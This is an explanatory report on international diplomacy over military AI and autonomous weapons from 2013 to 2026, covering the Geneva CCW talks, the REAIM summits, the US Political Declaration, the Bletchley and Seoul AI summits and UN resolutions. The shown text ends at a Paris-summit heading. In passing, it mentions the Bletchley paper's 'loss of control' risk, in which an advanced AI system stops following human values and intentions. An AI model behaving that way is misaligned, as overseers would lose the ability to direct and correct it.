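# Military AI at international summits: what has been agreed, under what pressures, and how long binding rules remain possible

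## What military AI covers, who discusses it, and the first talks from 2013 to 2022

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for tasks that once needed human perception or reasoning, such as recognising a vehicle in a photograph, forecasting a shortage or choosing a target. Governments have discussed international rules for it since 2013, beginning in Geneva with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. From 2023 they also discussed other military uses and met in more places, including a series of summits and the UN General Assembly in New York. As of December 2026, no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons or any other military use of AI. Governments have produced principles, declarations and General Assembly resolutions, none of which creates a legal duty.

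The law of armed conflict, which diplomats call international humanitarian law, applies to these systems just as it does to rifles and bombs. It requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, to refrain from attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and to take feasible precautions. States agree on this, but they have disagreed since the first meetings on whether the existing law is enough.

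### From spare parts to targets

Most military AI has no direct role in firing weapons. A legal note, *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), lists communications, logistics, planning, training and surveillance among its uses. In logistics, the US Air Force uses software to predict from maintenance records and sensor readings which aircraft parts are about to fail, so that mechanics can replace them beforehand. In intelligence analysis, the Pentagon's Project Maven, begun in 2017, trained image-recognition software to pick out vehicles and people in drone video that analysts had been searching by eye.

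Decision-support systems are closer to the use of force. They propose targets or plans to people, who then decide. The Guardian reported in April 2024 that Israel had used AI to identify 37,000 Hamas targets, according to Palayer and Bruun (2025) in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). An autonomous weapon attacks without a person approving the specific target. Israel's Harpy drone, for example, circles over an area until it detects a radar transmitter, then dives into it. The crew chooses the area and the kind of target, and the drone picks the individual radar.

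In practice, a decision-support system can differ little from an autonomous weapon. An officer who spends only a few seconds approving each target a machine proposes may exercise little judgment. According to the SIPRI chapter *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), states told the UN Secretary-General for a 2025 report that the risks of military AI include less time for targeting decisions. They also named benefits, including better precision and fewer errors than people make. Until 2023, though, diplomats focused almost entirely on autonomous weapons, and the Geneva talks still cover only those.

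### Four kinds of forum

The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, with the next due in Geneva in 2027. The host government decides whom to invite, normally selected governments, AI companies and researchers, and circulates a closing declaration that each government can choose to endorse. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) work in much the same way but cover only military AI. The Netherlands launched them in The Hague in 2023, and Seoul and A Coruña followed in 2024 and 2026. The organisers did not invite Russia to the first two, and China attended the Seoul meeting but did not endorse its text.

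Both series produce political declarations, which states endorse without taking on legal duties. A government that dislikes the wording can decline to endorse a declaration but cannot stop others from doing so, which makes it easy to end a summit with a document. The drawback for the host is that the states with the largest arsenals may be among those that decline.

All 193 member states have a seat and a vote in the UN General Assembly. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, decides by majority. In the 2025 session it adopted 63 proposals, 49 of them after a vote, and held another 160 votes on individual paragraphs, according to *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, by UN disarmament officials Ebo and Prizeman (2026). The resulting resolutions are generally recommendations, but the Assembly can also open treaty negotiations under rules that allow voting.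 It can adopt a finished treaty by vote, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus. Such a treaty binds only the states that join it.

The fourth forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose parties meet in Geneva. It has 128 parties, according to the United Nations' treaty register, but only 73 took part in the 2022 talks on autonomous weapons. States outside the treaty, campaign groups and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps to develop humanitarian law, may attend as observers. The CCW's founding text provides for new binding rules on particular weapons, which neither summit series has the power to make, but the CCW also has the most demanding procedure for making decisions.

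### How a CCW protocol comes about, and how one party can stop it

The convention sets out rules on membership and procedure, while five separate protocols contain the bans and restrictions. These protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded munitions left behind after fighting. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, describes the 1995 laser protocol as a ban that preceded any use of the weapon, and advocates of rules on autonomous weapons often cite it for that reason. The parties adopted their most recent protocol in 2003.

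Article 8 of the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980) sets out how to add a protocol. Any party may propose one on a category of weapon that the existing protocols do not cover. The UN Secretary-General sends the proposal to all parties and convenes a conference open to all states if a majority of the parties, and at least eighteen, agree. A Review Conference, which parties normally hold every five years and which can set a new mandate, may also consider a proposal. The conference adopts the protocol "in the same manner as this Convention". The protocol enters into force for the first twenty consenting states six months after the twentieth gives notice of its consent.

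The word "consensus" does not appear in that passage. Tim Caughley of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research explained on the blog Disarmament Insight (2011) that states adopted the 1980 convention by consensus, so adopting a protocol in the same manner also requires consensus. Rule 34 in the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) only refers decisions back to Article 8. Caughley traced the vagueness to 1980, when opponents of a strict consensus rule let the convention through because its text caused little disagreement, but reserved their position for the future. On his reading, the parties need consensus to adopt a protocol but could vote on lesser matters, such as which of two rival drafts to work from.

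In practice, however, the mandate that the parties gave their autonomous weapons talks in 2021 requires consensus for both the work and the report, so a single objection can block even a recommendation to begin negotiating.

Consensus in this setting means that no state formally objects. Ebo and Prizeman point out that this requires less than unanimity, since a government may let a text pass and put its reservations on record. But any delegation willing to object can block a text, however large the majority, and several states now speak of a de facto veto. A state does not need this veto to protect itself, because consent to each CCW protocol is optional and it could simply decline to join one it dislikes. Under consensus, it can also keep every other party from adopting the text in that forum.

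The consensus rule has a reasonable defence. Many states regard consensus as the source of a security agreement's legitimacy, and in the CCW it has kept the main military powers in the negotiations. The convention's preamble stresses the wish to have "militarily significant States" as parties. A restriction that no large producer of the weapon accepts may have little effect on the battlefield. But Caughley argued that even the possibility of a vote makes negotiators focus and improves the eventual compromise. The Conference on Disarmament, Geneva's other consensus body, has negotiated nothing for more than 25 years, and Ebo and Prizeman observe that states there can hide behind an objector whose view they share. The same could happen in the CCW, so a single delegation's objection may not show how many states oppose a proposal.

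### The first talks and the guiding principles

*Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, Boulanin's SIPRI chapter on 2022, dates the debate in the CCW from 2013. Informal meetings began in 2014. In December 2016 the Fifth Review Conference replaced them with a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons, which began work in 2017. Despite its name, the group consists of government delegations, and every CCW party may send one.

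According to Bruun's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, the previous year's chapter, the group's first mandate was to explore and agree on possible recommendations, which allowed only discussion. In August 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a negotiating mandate, which sets out what states will negotiate, in what form and by when. They wanted a binding instrument, meaning a treaty or protocol that creates legal duties for the states that join it. The parties did not agree to the proposal, but in 2019 they widened the group's task to considering, clarifying and possibly developing the "normative and operational framework", a phrase broad enough to cover a treaty, a handbook or a restatement of existing law.

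The group's main product in these years was a list of eleven guiding principles, which the CCW parties endorsed in November 2019. Under these principles, international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons. Humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and commanders must be able to answer for them within a chain of command. States should review new weapons for legality, guard against theft and hacking, and assess risks during design. They should also avoid describing the machines in human terms, consider how the technology might help compliance with the law, and not hinder its peaceful uses. The last principle is that the CCW is an appropriate framework for the subject, one that balances military necessity and humanitarian concerns.

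Under the eleventh principle, agreed in 2019, interaction between humans and machines may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life and should ensure that the weapon's use complies with the law. The ICRC (2019) welcomed this addition to the ten principles agreed in 2018. Article 36 (2019), a British campaign group, was less positive, observing that the 2019 version differed from the 2018 version only in this paragraph and that France and Germany were already presenting the list elsewhere as a political declaration.

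The principles gave later talks only a common starting point. They do not prohibit or define any weapon. They require human involvement but do not specify how much or when. For years afterwards, states could quote them whether or not they wanted a treaty.

### Does existing law suffice?

One camp holds that humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons and that states need help applying it. The other holds that the law leaves gaps that only new prohibitions and restrictions can close. Ten written proposals from 2022, which Boulanin sorted by their premise, show most clearly who held each view.

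| Premise | Sponsors in 2022 | What they proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law suffices | United Kingdom; United States with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom; Russia | Voluntary measures to support compliance |
| New limits are needed, in binding form | Chile and Mexico; Argentina with various partners (three papers); Venezuela for the Non-Aligned Movement | A treaty or a new CCW protocol |
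| New limits are needed, legal form left open | China; a group of European states including France and Germany | A ban on some autonomous weapons and rules for the rest |

The first camp was less united than the table suggests. Russia told the group in 2021 that humanitarian law was sufficient and opposed any new norms, though it would accept a non-binding manual. The United States wanted the talks to produce guidance that strengthens the application of existing law, and promoted a code of conduct that year. It argued that autonomous weapons could sometimes improve on ethical standards by being accurate and keeping soldiers out of danger. France, Japan, Russia and the United States all maintained that humanitarian law does not explicitly require human involvement, and that handing some tasks to machines may be lawful and may even improve compliance. Several military powers warned that regulation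 would be premature and would forfeit these benefits. India treated the legal review of weapons as a national matter and objected to international standards for it.

Austria, Brazil and the ICRC replied that compliance requires value judgements that nobody can delegate. Their best example is the rule on excessive civilian harm, because there is no agreed way to weigh expected deaths against military advantage in numbers. Supporters of new rules also feared that targeting by algorithm would reproduce social bias and so misidentify civilians. Russia and the United States thought it premature to write this concern into recommendations. Support for new rules grew during 2021. The ICRC endorsed binding rules in May, and a cross-regional alliance started by Costa Rica, Panama, Peru, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Uruguay had thirteen members by December.

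Much of the disagreement comes from different readings of existing law. If the law requires people to weigh and decide for themselves, a weapon that takes over that judgment is already legally doubtful, and a treaty would largely spell out what the law implies. Another reading is that the law concerns results. A machine that hits fewer civilians than a frightened soldier would then comply better, and a duty of human control would be a new burden. Those who consider existing law sufficient still have to explain what it requires of the person who launches the weapon, and in 2021 the group could not agree on an answer.

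### Human control and the two-tier approach

The majority's answer was "human control". Others preferred "judgement" or "involvement", and Canada, Israel and the United States were among those that kept "control" out of the agreed language. Control suggests that a person can supervise the weapon and stop it, whereas judgement may be limited to the decision to launch, made by an officer who knows the weapon, the area and the likely targets. American policy has required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" since 2012. A Harpy crew could meet that standard more easily than the one in Chile and Mexico's 2022 paper, which recommended that weapons allow for constant human supervision.

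During this dispute over wording, a two-tier approach that most delegations could work with was taking shape. It would ban some autonomous weapons and place limits and requirements on the rest. France and Germany inspired an early version in 2021, which would have banned "fully" autonomous weapons and regulated "partially" autonomous ones. Several delegations doubted that anyone could distinguish legally between degrees of autonomy. Opinion then moved towards judging weapons by how armed forces use them and banning those that cannot comply with humanitarian law.

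The two-tier approach was popular largely because its first tier could be limited to weapons that nobody can use lawfully. Such weapons are already unlawful, so this asks no state to give anything up. Even the United States acknowledged in 2022 that the two tiers were compatible with its own proposals. There was less agreement on expanding the first tier. Some delegations wanted to add weapons that are inherently unpredictable or that escape "meaningful human control". The ICRC, with Argentina, the Philippines and Palestine, wanted to allow the use of autonomous weapons only against objects, not people; France, the Netherlands and Switzerland questioned whether the law could support such limits. States also disagreed on what form the rules should take. The United States wanted to settle their content before deciding whether they should be binding. Treaty supporters answered that the CCW exists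 partly to write binding humanitarian law.

### The Sixth Review Conference

The group's mandate ran out in 2021, and a Review Conference was due that December. Delegations met for 20 days between August and December, more than in any previous year. The chair, the Belgian ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, proposed that the parties first record their common ground in a political declaration and then give the group a new mandate to work towards an "instrument" on the regulation of weapons.

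Both steps met resistance. India, Turkey and the United States called the draft declaration premature and wanted it to stay within the guiding principles. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland and Mexico thought such a limited declaration would ignore the progress of recent years. On the mandate, the United States objected that the word "instrument" implied a treaty and prejudged the outcome. Russia and India asked for the 2019 mandate to continue unchanged. By the last day only a few paragraphs remained, including one recording that the group had considered various proposals and reached no consensus. The rest became a summary under the chair's own name, which did not commit any state.

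Sources differ on which states were to blame for the failure. Stop Killer Robots' *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021), written by the coalition that campaigns for a treaty, lists the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Russia among the states that used the consensus rule to strip out the substance. Bruun reports that many delegations saw Russia as a significant obstacle, and Boulanin attributes much of the failure to Russia, India and Cuba. The positions on record fit an account somewhere between these. The United States resisted both the declaration as drafted and any wording that pointed to a treaty, but it engaged with the text, whereas Russia rejected the chair's plan outright.

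The Review Conference met from 13 to 17 December 2021 and launched no negotiations. Informal consultations had produced a compromise mandate, which the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) quotes in full. The group was to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", taking account of the existing protocols and of "other options". It received ten days of meetings for 2022, although most delegations had asked for fifteen or twenty. Treaty supporters could point to the mention of protocols, but experts cited in the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* saw no mandate for substantive work on a binding measure. The ICRC said opportunities had been missed, though it thought the wording left states free to act if they wished.

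Human Rights Watch, in *Countering Consensus through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021), treated the conference as proof of the dangers of deciding by consensus, since a few countries had also blocked progress on incendiary weapons. Sixteen states also complained, declaring jointly that those who invoke a veto should do so "responsibly and seldom". The signatories included the NATO members Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Norway, as well as Switzerland, which did not then support a binding instrument. Their frustration was therefore at least as much about how the forum worked as about the lack of a treaty.

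The 2022 talks opened on 7 March, less than two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia asked to postpone them, saying, among other things, that sanctions had kept some of its experts from flying directly to Geneva and that this was discrimination. Delegations spent two of the five days arguing over whether and how to meet, until the Brazilian chair, Flávio Soares Damico, made the session informal. In July, Russia, and at times Cuba and India, took up much of the speaking time with procedural issues such as the participation of campaign groups.

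The final report records that delegations had discussed options ranging from a binding instrument to "no further legal measures", and it recommends that they intensify their consideration of proposals. Damico's draft had included language on limits to the design and use of autonomous weapons and on the human role in using them, but the final version left most of it out. Boulanin judges that positions had moved closer, with most states ready to develop the rules along two-tier lines, and that the consensus requirement kept this out of the official text. That is plausible given the written proposals, though states can be ready to discuss two tiers without agreeing on what each would contain.

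### The claim that time is short

In July 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to conclude a binding instrument by 2026, and a year later he warned that time was "running out" for preventive action. The Seventh Review Conference, in November 2026, fell within his deadline.

Such warnings rest on the idea of a feasibility window, the period in which the states that matter would still accept binding rules and the rules could still change what is built or used. On this view, the window can close for political or practical reasons. Politically, governments that might have agreed to limits will become unwilling as armed forces come to rely on autonomous weapons and rivalry among the powers sharpens. Practically, a treaty might come into force but change very little once manufacturers have sold such weapons widely and armies have trained and planned around them.

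Either condition can hold without the other. States might accept a ban on weapons that nobody wants anymore, or refuse one when it would do the most good. The claim also depends on which states matter. In the CCW every party matters, because each can object. A treaty made elsewhere could begin without the main producers, but its supporters would have to show that it could influence producers that hadn't joined.

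## 2023 and 2024: AI safety summits leave military uses aside and separate military summits begin

The first REAIM summit, on military AI, took place in The Hague in February 2023. The first AI summit, on the safety of the most advanced civilian systems, followed at Bletchley Park that November. Many of the same governments attended both but discussed military and civilian AI separately, and European lawmakers also left military uses out of the first binding laws on AI. Meanwhile, supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons turned to the UN General Assembly after making little progress in Geneva, where decisions require consensus.

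### The Hague, February 2023

The Dutch hosts planned their summit around what the Geneva talks did not cover. In its call for proposals, the Government of the Netherlands (2022) acknowledged the concerns about lethal autonomous weapons but left them to "the appropriate fora", and gave REAIM the broader subject of military applications of AI. According to its *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023), about 2,000 delegates from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups attended. Companies exhibited their products in a dedicated hall.

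REAIM (2023) published the outcome as a 25-point Call to Action. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* reports that 57 governments agreed to it, including China and the United States. Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa did not. China signed even though it recommended working through the UN, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*.

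The governments committed to very little. Most points begin with a verb such as "acknowledge", "recognise" or "invite". The endorsers said they would work to keep humans responsible and accountable for decisions made with AI, and they stressed human oversight while noting that people have limited time and capacity for it. They recognised that armed forces might suffer by adopting AI too late, and might cause inadvertent harm by adopting it before enough testing. They invited states to write national strategies and share good practice. The text mentions neither nuclear weapons nor autonomous weapons. According to Reuters, human rights experts and academics objected that the statement was not binding and did not deal with concerns such as AI-guided drones. Both criticisms were accurate, though a stricter text might not have had both Chinese and American support.

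The Dutch government also announced a Global Commission of experts to clarify how to define military AI and set out the conditions for governing it. The commission could advise governments but had no authority over them.

### The US Political Declaration

At the same summit, the US State Department presented its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It was written only for governments and was more specific than the Call. The first version contained twelve "best practices", which extended to other countries the principles that the Pentagon had adopted in 2020 and NATO in 2021. Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, described the American approach as "responsible speed".

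Eight months later, Washington had still not announced any endorsements. An official of Stop Killer Robots had called the declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and an attempt to undermine a treaty. Bruun and colleagues explain that some governments thought endorsing the first version would mean accepting nuclear weapons as legitimate, because it included a clause on AI in nuclear command and control. The State Department dropped the clause and issued a revised version in November 2023.

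The revised *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* has ten measures. Endorsing states should, among other things:

- take steps such as legal reviews to ensure that they use military AI lawfully
- have senior officials oversee the development and deployment of systems with "high-consequence applications"
- train the people who use these systems, so that they do not simply defer to the machine
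- give each system a well-defined use and test it throughout its life
- be able to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways

In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023), two US defence officials, one of whom had helped to develop the declaration, write that it adds no obligations under international law. It covers payroll and recruitment software as well as weapons and decision-support systems. The drafters intended the measure requiring auditable methods and data to let a state's own defence personnel audit them, not to give outsiders access. Endorsing states promise to release "appropriate information" about what they have done, but each decides what is appropriate. A government could therefore endorse all ten measures without giving other governments a way to check whether it follows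 them.

The United States announced the first endorsements on 1 November 2023, the opening day of the Bletchley summit, but they were not part of the summit's business. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) names 31 countries besides the United States, only ten of which were represented at Bletchley. Harris (2023) gave the number as 30 that afternoon in *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a speech at the US embassy in London. *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails* (2023), a news report, nonetheless credits the people gathered for the summit with this progress, made "more quietly" than their work on other risks.

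By mid-November 45 countries had joined the declaration, including the REAIM hosts (the Netherlands and South Korea) but not China, according to Wang in *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*. Bruun and colleagues counted 58 at the end of 2024. The endorsers first met in Washington in March 2024 and set up working groups on testing, on training and documentation, and on legal review and oversight. Austria helped to lead this work while also leading the effort at the UN for a treaty on autonomous weapons, so at least one treaty supporter did not regard the declaration as a rival to a treaty.

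### What the Bletchley summit covered

The British government set the summit's scope in a short introductory paper, *AI Safety Summit* (2023). The summit would cover two kinds of risk from "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. The first risk was misuse, for example by a "bad actor" who uses AI to help carry out a biological attack or a cyberattack, or to interfere with critical systems. The paper elsewhere refers to misuse by "non-state actors". The second risk was loss of control, in which an advanced system no longer follows human values and intentions.

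The paper also lists risks that the summit would leave mainly to others, such as misinformation, bias and mass automation. It names the Council of Europe and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development among the bodies already working on other harms. The paper does not list military use by states among the summit's subjects or among the risks left to others.

As planned, the summit left military uses aside. Representatives of 28 countries, including China, and the European Union agreed to the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which expresses particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology but does not mention armed forces or war. According to the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), none of the eight roundtables on the first day was about military use, though participants in the one on loss of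 control concluded that there are "decisions that should not be handed to an AI system". They did not list any, although delegates in Geneva had been arguing for years about an obvious candidate, the decision to attack a person.

The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) comes closest to an official explanation. Military use was "not the main subject of discussion on either day", but participants had noted it as a further risk, and "to that end" the UK and other nations welcomed the REAIM summit in The Hague. This suggests a division of labour between the two series of summits, though the summary does not give this as the reason for the agenda. In a House of Lords debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2024), a member of the committee that had studied AI in weapon systems called the summit a welcome initiative but complained that "it did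 not cover defence".

In August 2023, *UK summit is first step on long road to global AI safety*, an opinion article on the British technology news site UKTN, argued that China should attend but predicted that military matters would be off the agenda if it did. The writer thought that tension between China and the United States, and the importance of arms manufacturing to the British economy, would make the subject too difficult. If China stayed away, the article said, some discussion was likely but would probably be inconclusive.

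After the summit, Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, made a similar point about cyberattacks. He said in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* that delegates seemed to have discussed only the threat from non-state actors, whereas many American specialists worry mainly about China. The hosts had invited China in order to rise above the rivalry, so they could hardly let the meeting turn into an argument between rivals.

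The summit left out military AI, as forecast, but that does not show that the government dropped the subject for China's sake. Neither writer cites a British official or document saying so. The hosts had other reasons to leave it out. They wanted a small meeting of about 100 people, the science secretary and two representatives of the prime minister were preparing it, and a separate summit had covered military AI nine months earlier.

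### The AI Seoul Summit and the first AI laws

South Korea and the UK held the second AI summit in May 2024. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the summit's three texts: a leaders' declaration by ten countries and the European Union, an annex on safety research, and a statement by ministers of 27 countries and the EU. Weapons come up only in the ministers' statement, which describes the risk that an AI model might help non-state actors develop or acquire chemical or biological weapons.

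The ministers also recognised their role in managing the risks of "commercially or publicly available" frontier models. This phrase arguably excludes a model that a company adapts for one army and sells to nobody else, although nothing in the texts indicates that the ministers chose it for this reason. China did not sign any of the three texts.

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, excludes defence more explicitly. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by private companies or ministries. Because the exemption covers only exclusive use, the Act applies if a police force takes over a military surveillance system for ordinary law enforcement. Recital 24, in the Act's preamble, gives as reasons that national security remains the responsibility of the member states and that public international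 law is a more appropriate framework for AI connected with lethal force.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 3(4) excludes national defence from the convention because the organisation's founding statute of 1949 excludes defence from all its work. Article 3(2) also lets states that join leave out activities that protect their national security, provided that these activities respect international law and democratic institutions.

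Armed forces using AI still have to obey humanitarian law. But the EU's detailed requirements on risk management, documentation and human oversight, which regulators can enforce with fines, do not apply to purely military targeting systems. In 2024 no international body was preparing equivalent requirements for such systems.

### From the Call to Action to the Blueprint

The second REAIM summit met in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024 and produced the 20-point Blueprint for Action (REAIM, *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, 2024). Lee reported that 96 nations sent government representatives and that the guidelines were more practical than the previous year's, though still not legally binding (*South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in the military*). South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted 61 supporting states when the meeting closed (*Outcome of Responsible AI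 in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024*, 2024), and Bruun and colleagues later counted 63.

| | Call to Action, February 2023 | Blueprint for Action, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsing states | 57, including China and the United States | 61 at the close, including the United States but not China |
| Human role | Responsibility, accountability and oversight | The same, plus "appropriate human involvement", including judgement and control over the use of force |
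| Legal reviews | No mention | Encouragement to develop effective procedures |
| Nuclear weapons | No mention | Human control and involvement in actions critical to decisions on their use |
| Autonomous weapons | No mention | AI-enabled weapons listed as needing attention; the Geneva talks acknowledged |
| Data | Protection and quality control from early in the design | A need for further discussion of "adequate data governance" |

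The Blueprint is more specific about the dangers. Besides weapons, it names decision-support systems for combat, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. It also repeats the principle, agreed in Geneva in 2019, that accountability can never pass to a machine. Researchers at Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies thought the parts on human control over nuclear weapons, legal reviews and data governance were especially useful for developing norms (RSIS, 2025). The first two were new, but the Call had been firmer on data. In 2023 the endorsers said that data governance mechanisms should be in place from the early design phase, while in 2024 they acknowledged only that they needed to discuss them.

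The stronger passages did not oblige anyone to do much either. The endorsers encouraged legal reviews, committed to "further discussions" on testing and oversight, and stressed that work on responsible use should not hamper research and development. Even so, about 30 of the governments present did not sign, according to *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* (Klare and Liang, 2024). China was one of them. When asked about it, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning gave no reason and said that China would remain "open and constructive" in working with others. India and Israel, which had earlier declined to endorse the Call, also attended without endorsing.

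The nuclear passage repeats almost word for word the clause that the United States had removed from its own declaration in 2023. It adds a phrase about "the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons", which addresses the concern of governments that had feared endorsing nuclear weapons.

### The 2026 deadline and the General Assembly

UN Secretary-General Guterres had little influence over either series of summits, and his proposals concerned autonomous weapons. In February 2023 he asked only for "internationally agreed limits". In July, in the policy brief *A New Agenda for Peace*, he called on states to "conclude, by 2026" a treaty that followed the two-tier approach. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that function without human control or oversight and cannot comply with humanitarian law, and regulate all others.

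In his report to the General Assembly in the summer of 2024, Guterres wrote that states should adopt the instrument by the end of 2026. He wrote that it should also prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, which he called "a moral line that must not be crossed". Some later reports wrongly say that he wanted states only to launch negotiations by 2026, which would be a far easier target. The confusion may come from a joint appeal in October 2023, in which he and the president of the ICRC asked leaders to launch negotiations and conclude them by 2026.

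Only states can open negotiations, and they had not accepted the date the Secretary-General proposed. In the Pact for the Future, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024, they committed to working towards an instrument on autonomous weapons "without prejudging its nature", but set no deadline.

Austria was the main sponsor of the effort in New York. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted resolution 78/241, its first on autonomous weapons, by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The United States voted in favour, China abstained, and Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, including those of states outside the CCW, but did not open negotiations. He received 58 submissions on behalf of more than 73 countries. Klare and Liang report that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots found support for some form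 of prohibition or regulation in 47 of them, though "some form" includes measures well short of a treaty. The group listed China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as opposed to a treaty or undecided.

While the submissions were coming in, Austria hosted governments at a conference in Vienna on 29 and 30 April 2024. More than 1,000 people attended from 144 countries, which is more countries than belong to the CCW. The Austrian foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, told them that this was "the Oppenheimer moment of our generation", after the physicist who directed the design of the first atomic bombs. He meant that governments could still act before autonomous weapons spread. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because the bomb had already been built when Robert Oppenheimer helped to write a plan for international control in 1946, and that plan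 failed. The conference ended with a non-binding summary by the Austrian chair, which Austria submitted for the Secretary-General's report.

In December 2024 the Assembly adopted a second Austrian resolution, 79/62, by 166 votes to 3, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia against. It provided for two days of informal consultations in New York in 2025, open to all member states, the ICRC and civil society. To reassure governments that preferred Geneva, the sponsors specified that the consultations would supplement the CCW talks, not replace them. Bruun and colleagues explain that New York was attractive because states could also discuss ethics, human rights, proliferation and regional stability there, which go beyond the humanitarian law at the centre of the Geneva talks.

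The Netherlands and South Korea took the subject of their summits to the UN General Assembly the same year. Resolution 79/239, on AI in the military domain, received 159 votes, with Russia and North Korea against and five abstentions. It follows the spirit of the Blueprint but leaves out weapons of mass destruction. The Assembly also asked the Secretary-General to gather views on military AI other than autonomous weapons, which kept two subjects separate even though they often concern the same equipment. Russia objected that the resolution would fragment existing work such as the Geneva talks, that its key terms were unclear, and that it reflected the views of a non-inclusive group of states. The last complaint had some basis, since the REAIM organisers had twice left Russia out, but every UN member could vote on the resolution, and nearly all of those voting supported it.

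### The presidents' statement on nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, during a summit of Pacific economies. According to the White House, they affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons and stressed that states should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar nuclear commitment in 2022, but China had not.

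The statement came only two months after China had declined to endorse the Blueprint, so human control over nuclear use was probably not, in itself, what China objected to in Seoul. The Blueprint is broader than the statement, covering all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use, which could include the software that analyses warnings of an incoming attack. The presidents mentioned only the decision, so their wording would allow a machine to assess the warning and recommend a response, as long as a person gave the order. They agreed on no definitions and no means of checking compliance.

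### Two subjects, two sets of meetings

Supporters of separate summits can point to the speed of agreement at Bletchley. Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed on a declaration on the first day of their first meeting, while the Geneva group could not settle even a working definition of autonomous weapons after more than a decade of talks. Adding military use to the agenda would have brought much of that dispute to Bletchley. Brazil, India and Israel all attended but had stayed out of the Call to Action that February, so China was not the only likely objector.

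The argument that separation kept China in the talks is weaker. China had already endorsed a text devoted entirely to military AI in The Hague. It signed the declaration at Bletchley, but the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) does not list China among the governments for the second day's session on testing new models. It then signed none of the texts from the AI Seoul Summit, although they avoided military matters. In both series, China joined the first, general document and stayed out of the next, more detailed ones. These are only a handful of cases, and Beijing did not explain why it stayed out of the Blueprint, but they suggest that the detail of a commitment mattered at least as much to China as whether the subject was military.

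The separation also meant that military AI received less political attention. At Bletchley, heads of government and leading AI companies agreed on a plan for governments to help test new models before release, and commissioned a scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Britain and the United States announced institutes to do the testing. Military AI had no comparable programme. The most senior session at the Seoul REAIM summit was a ministerial roundtable, the Global Commission could only advise, and the American declaration left each state to monitor its own compliance.

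It is less certain that a place on the Bletchley agenda would have changed this. Companies wanted public trust and could let an outside institute test their models, whereas armed forces keep the performance of their systems secret from the governments they would have been negotiating with. From 2025, the hosts of the AI summits also shifted their attention from safety to investment. The November 2023 declaration could have taken the more modest step of naming military use as a risk and referring it to REAIM, as the British chair did in his summary. That would have put the subject before the leaders without asking them to negotiate it, though even this would have needed the agreement of governments that had refused to endorse the Call.

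## 2025 and 2026: the AI summits turn to investment and the UN separates civilian from military AI

France hosted the third AI summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-organiser. They called it the AI Action Summit and focused less than earlier hosts on the dangers of advanced models and more on putting AI to use. Military AI had no place at the earlier summits in Bletchley and Seoul, so this change did not displace it. It got slightly more room in Paris, with a side event and a separate declaration on weapons. Later that year, the UN General Assembly excluded military uses from the work of two new UN bodies on AI.

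### A new theme in Paris

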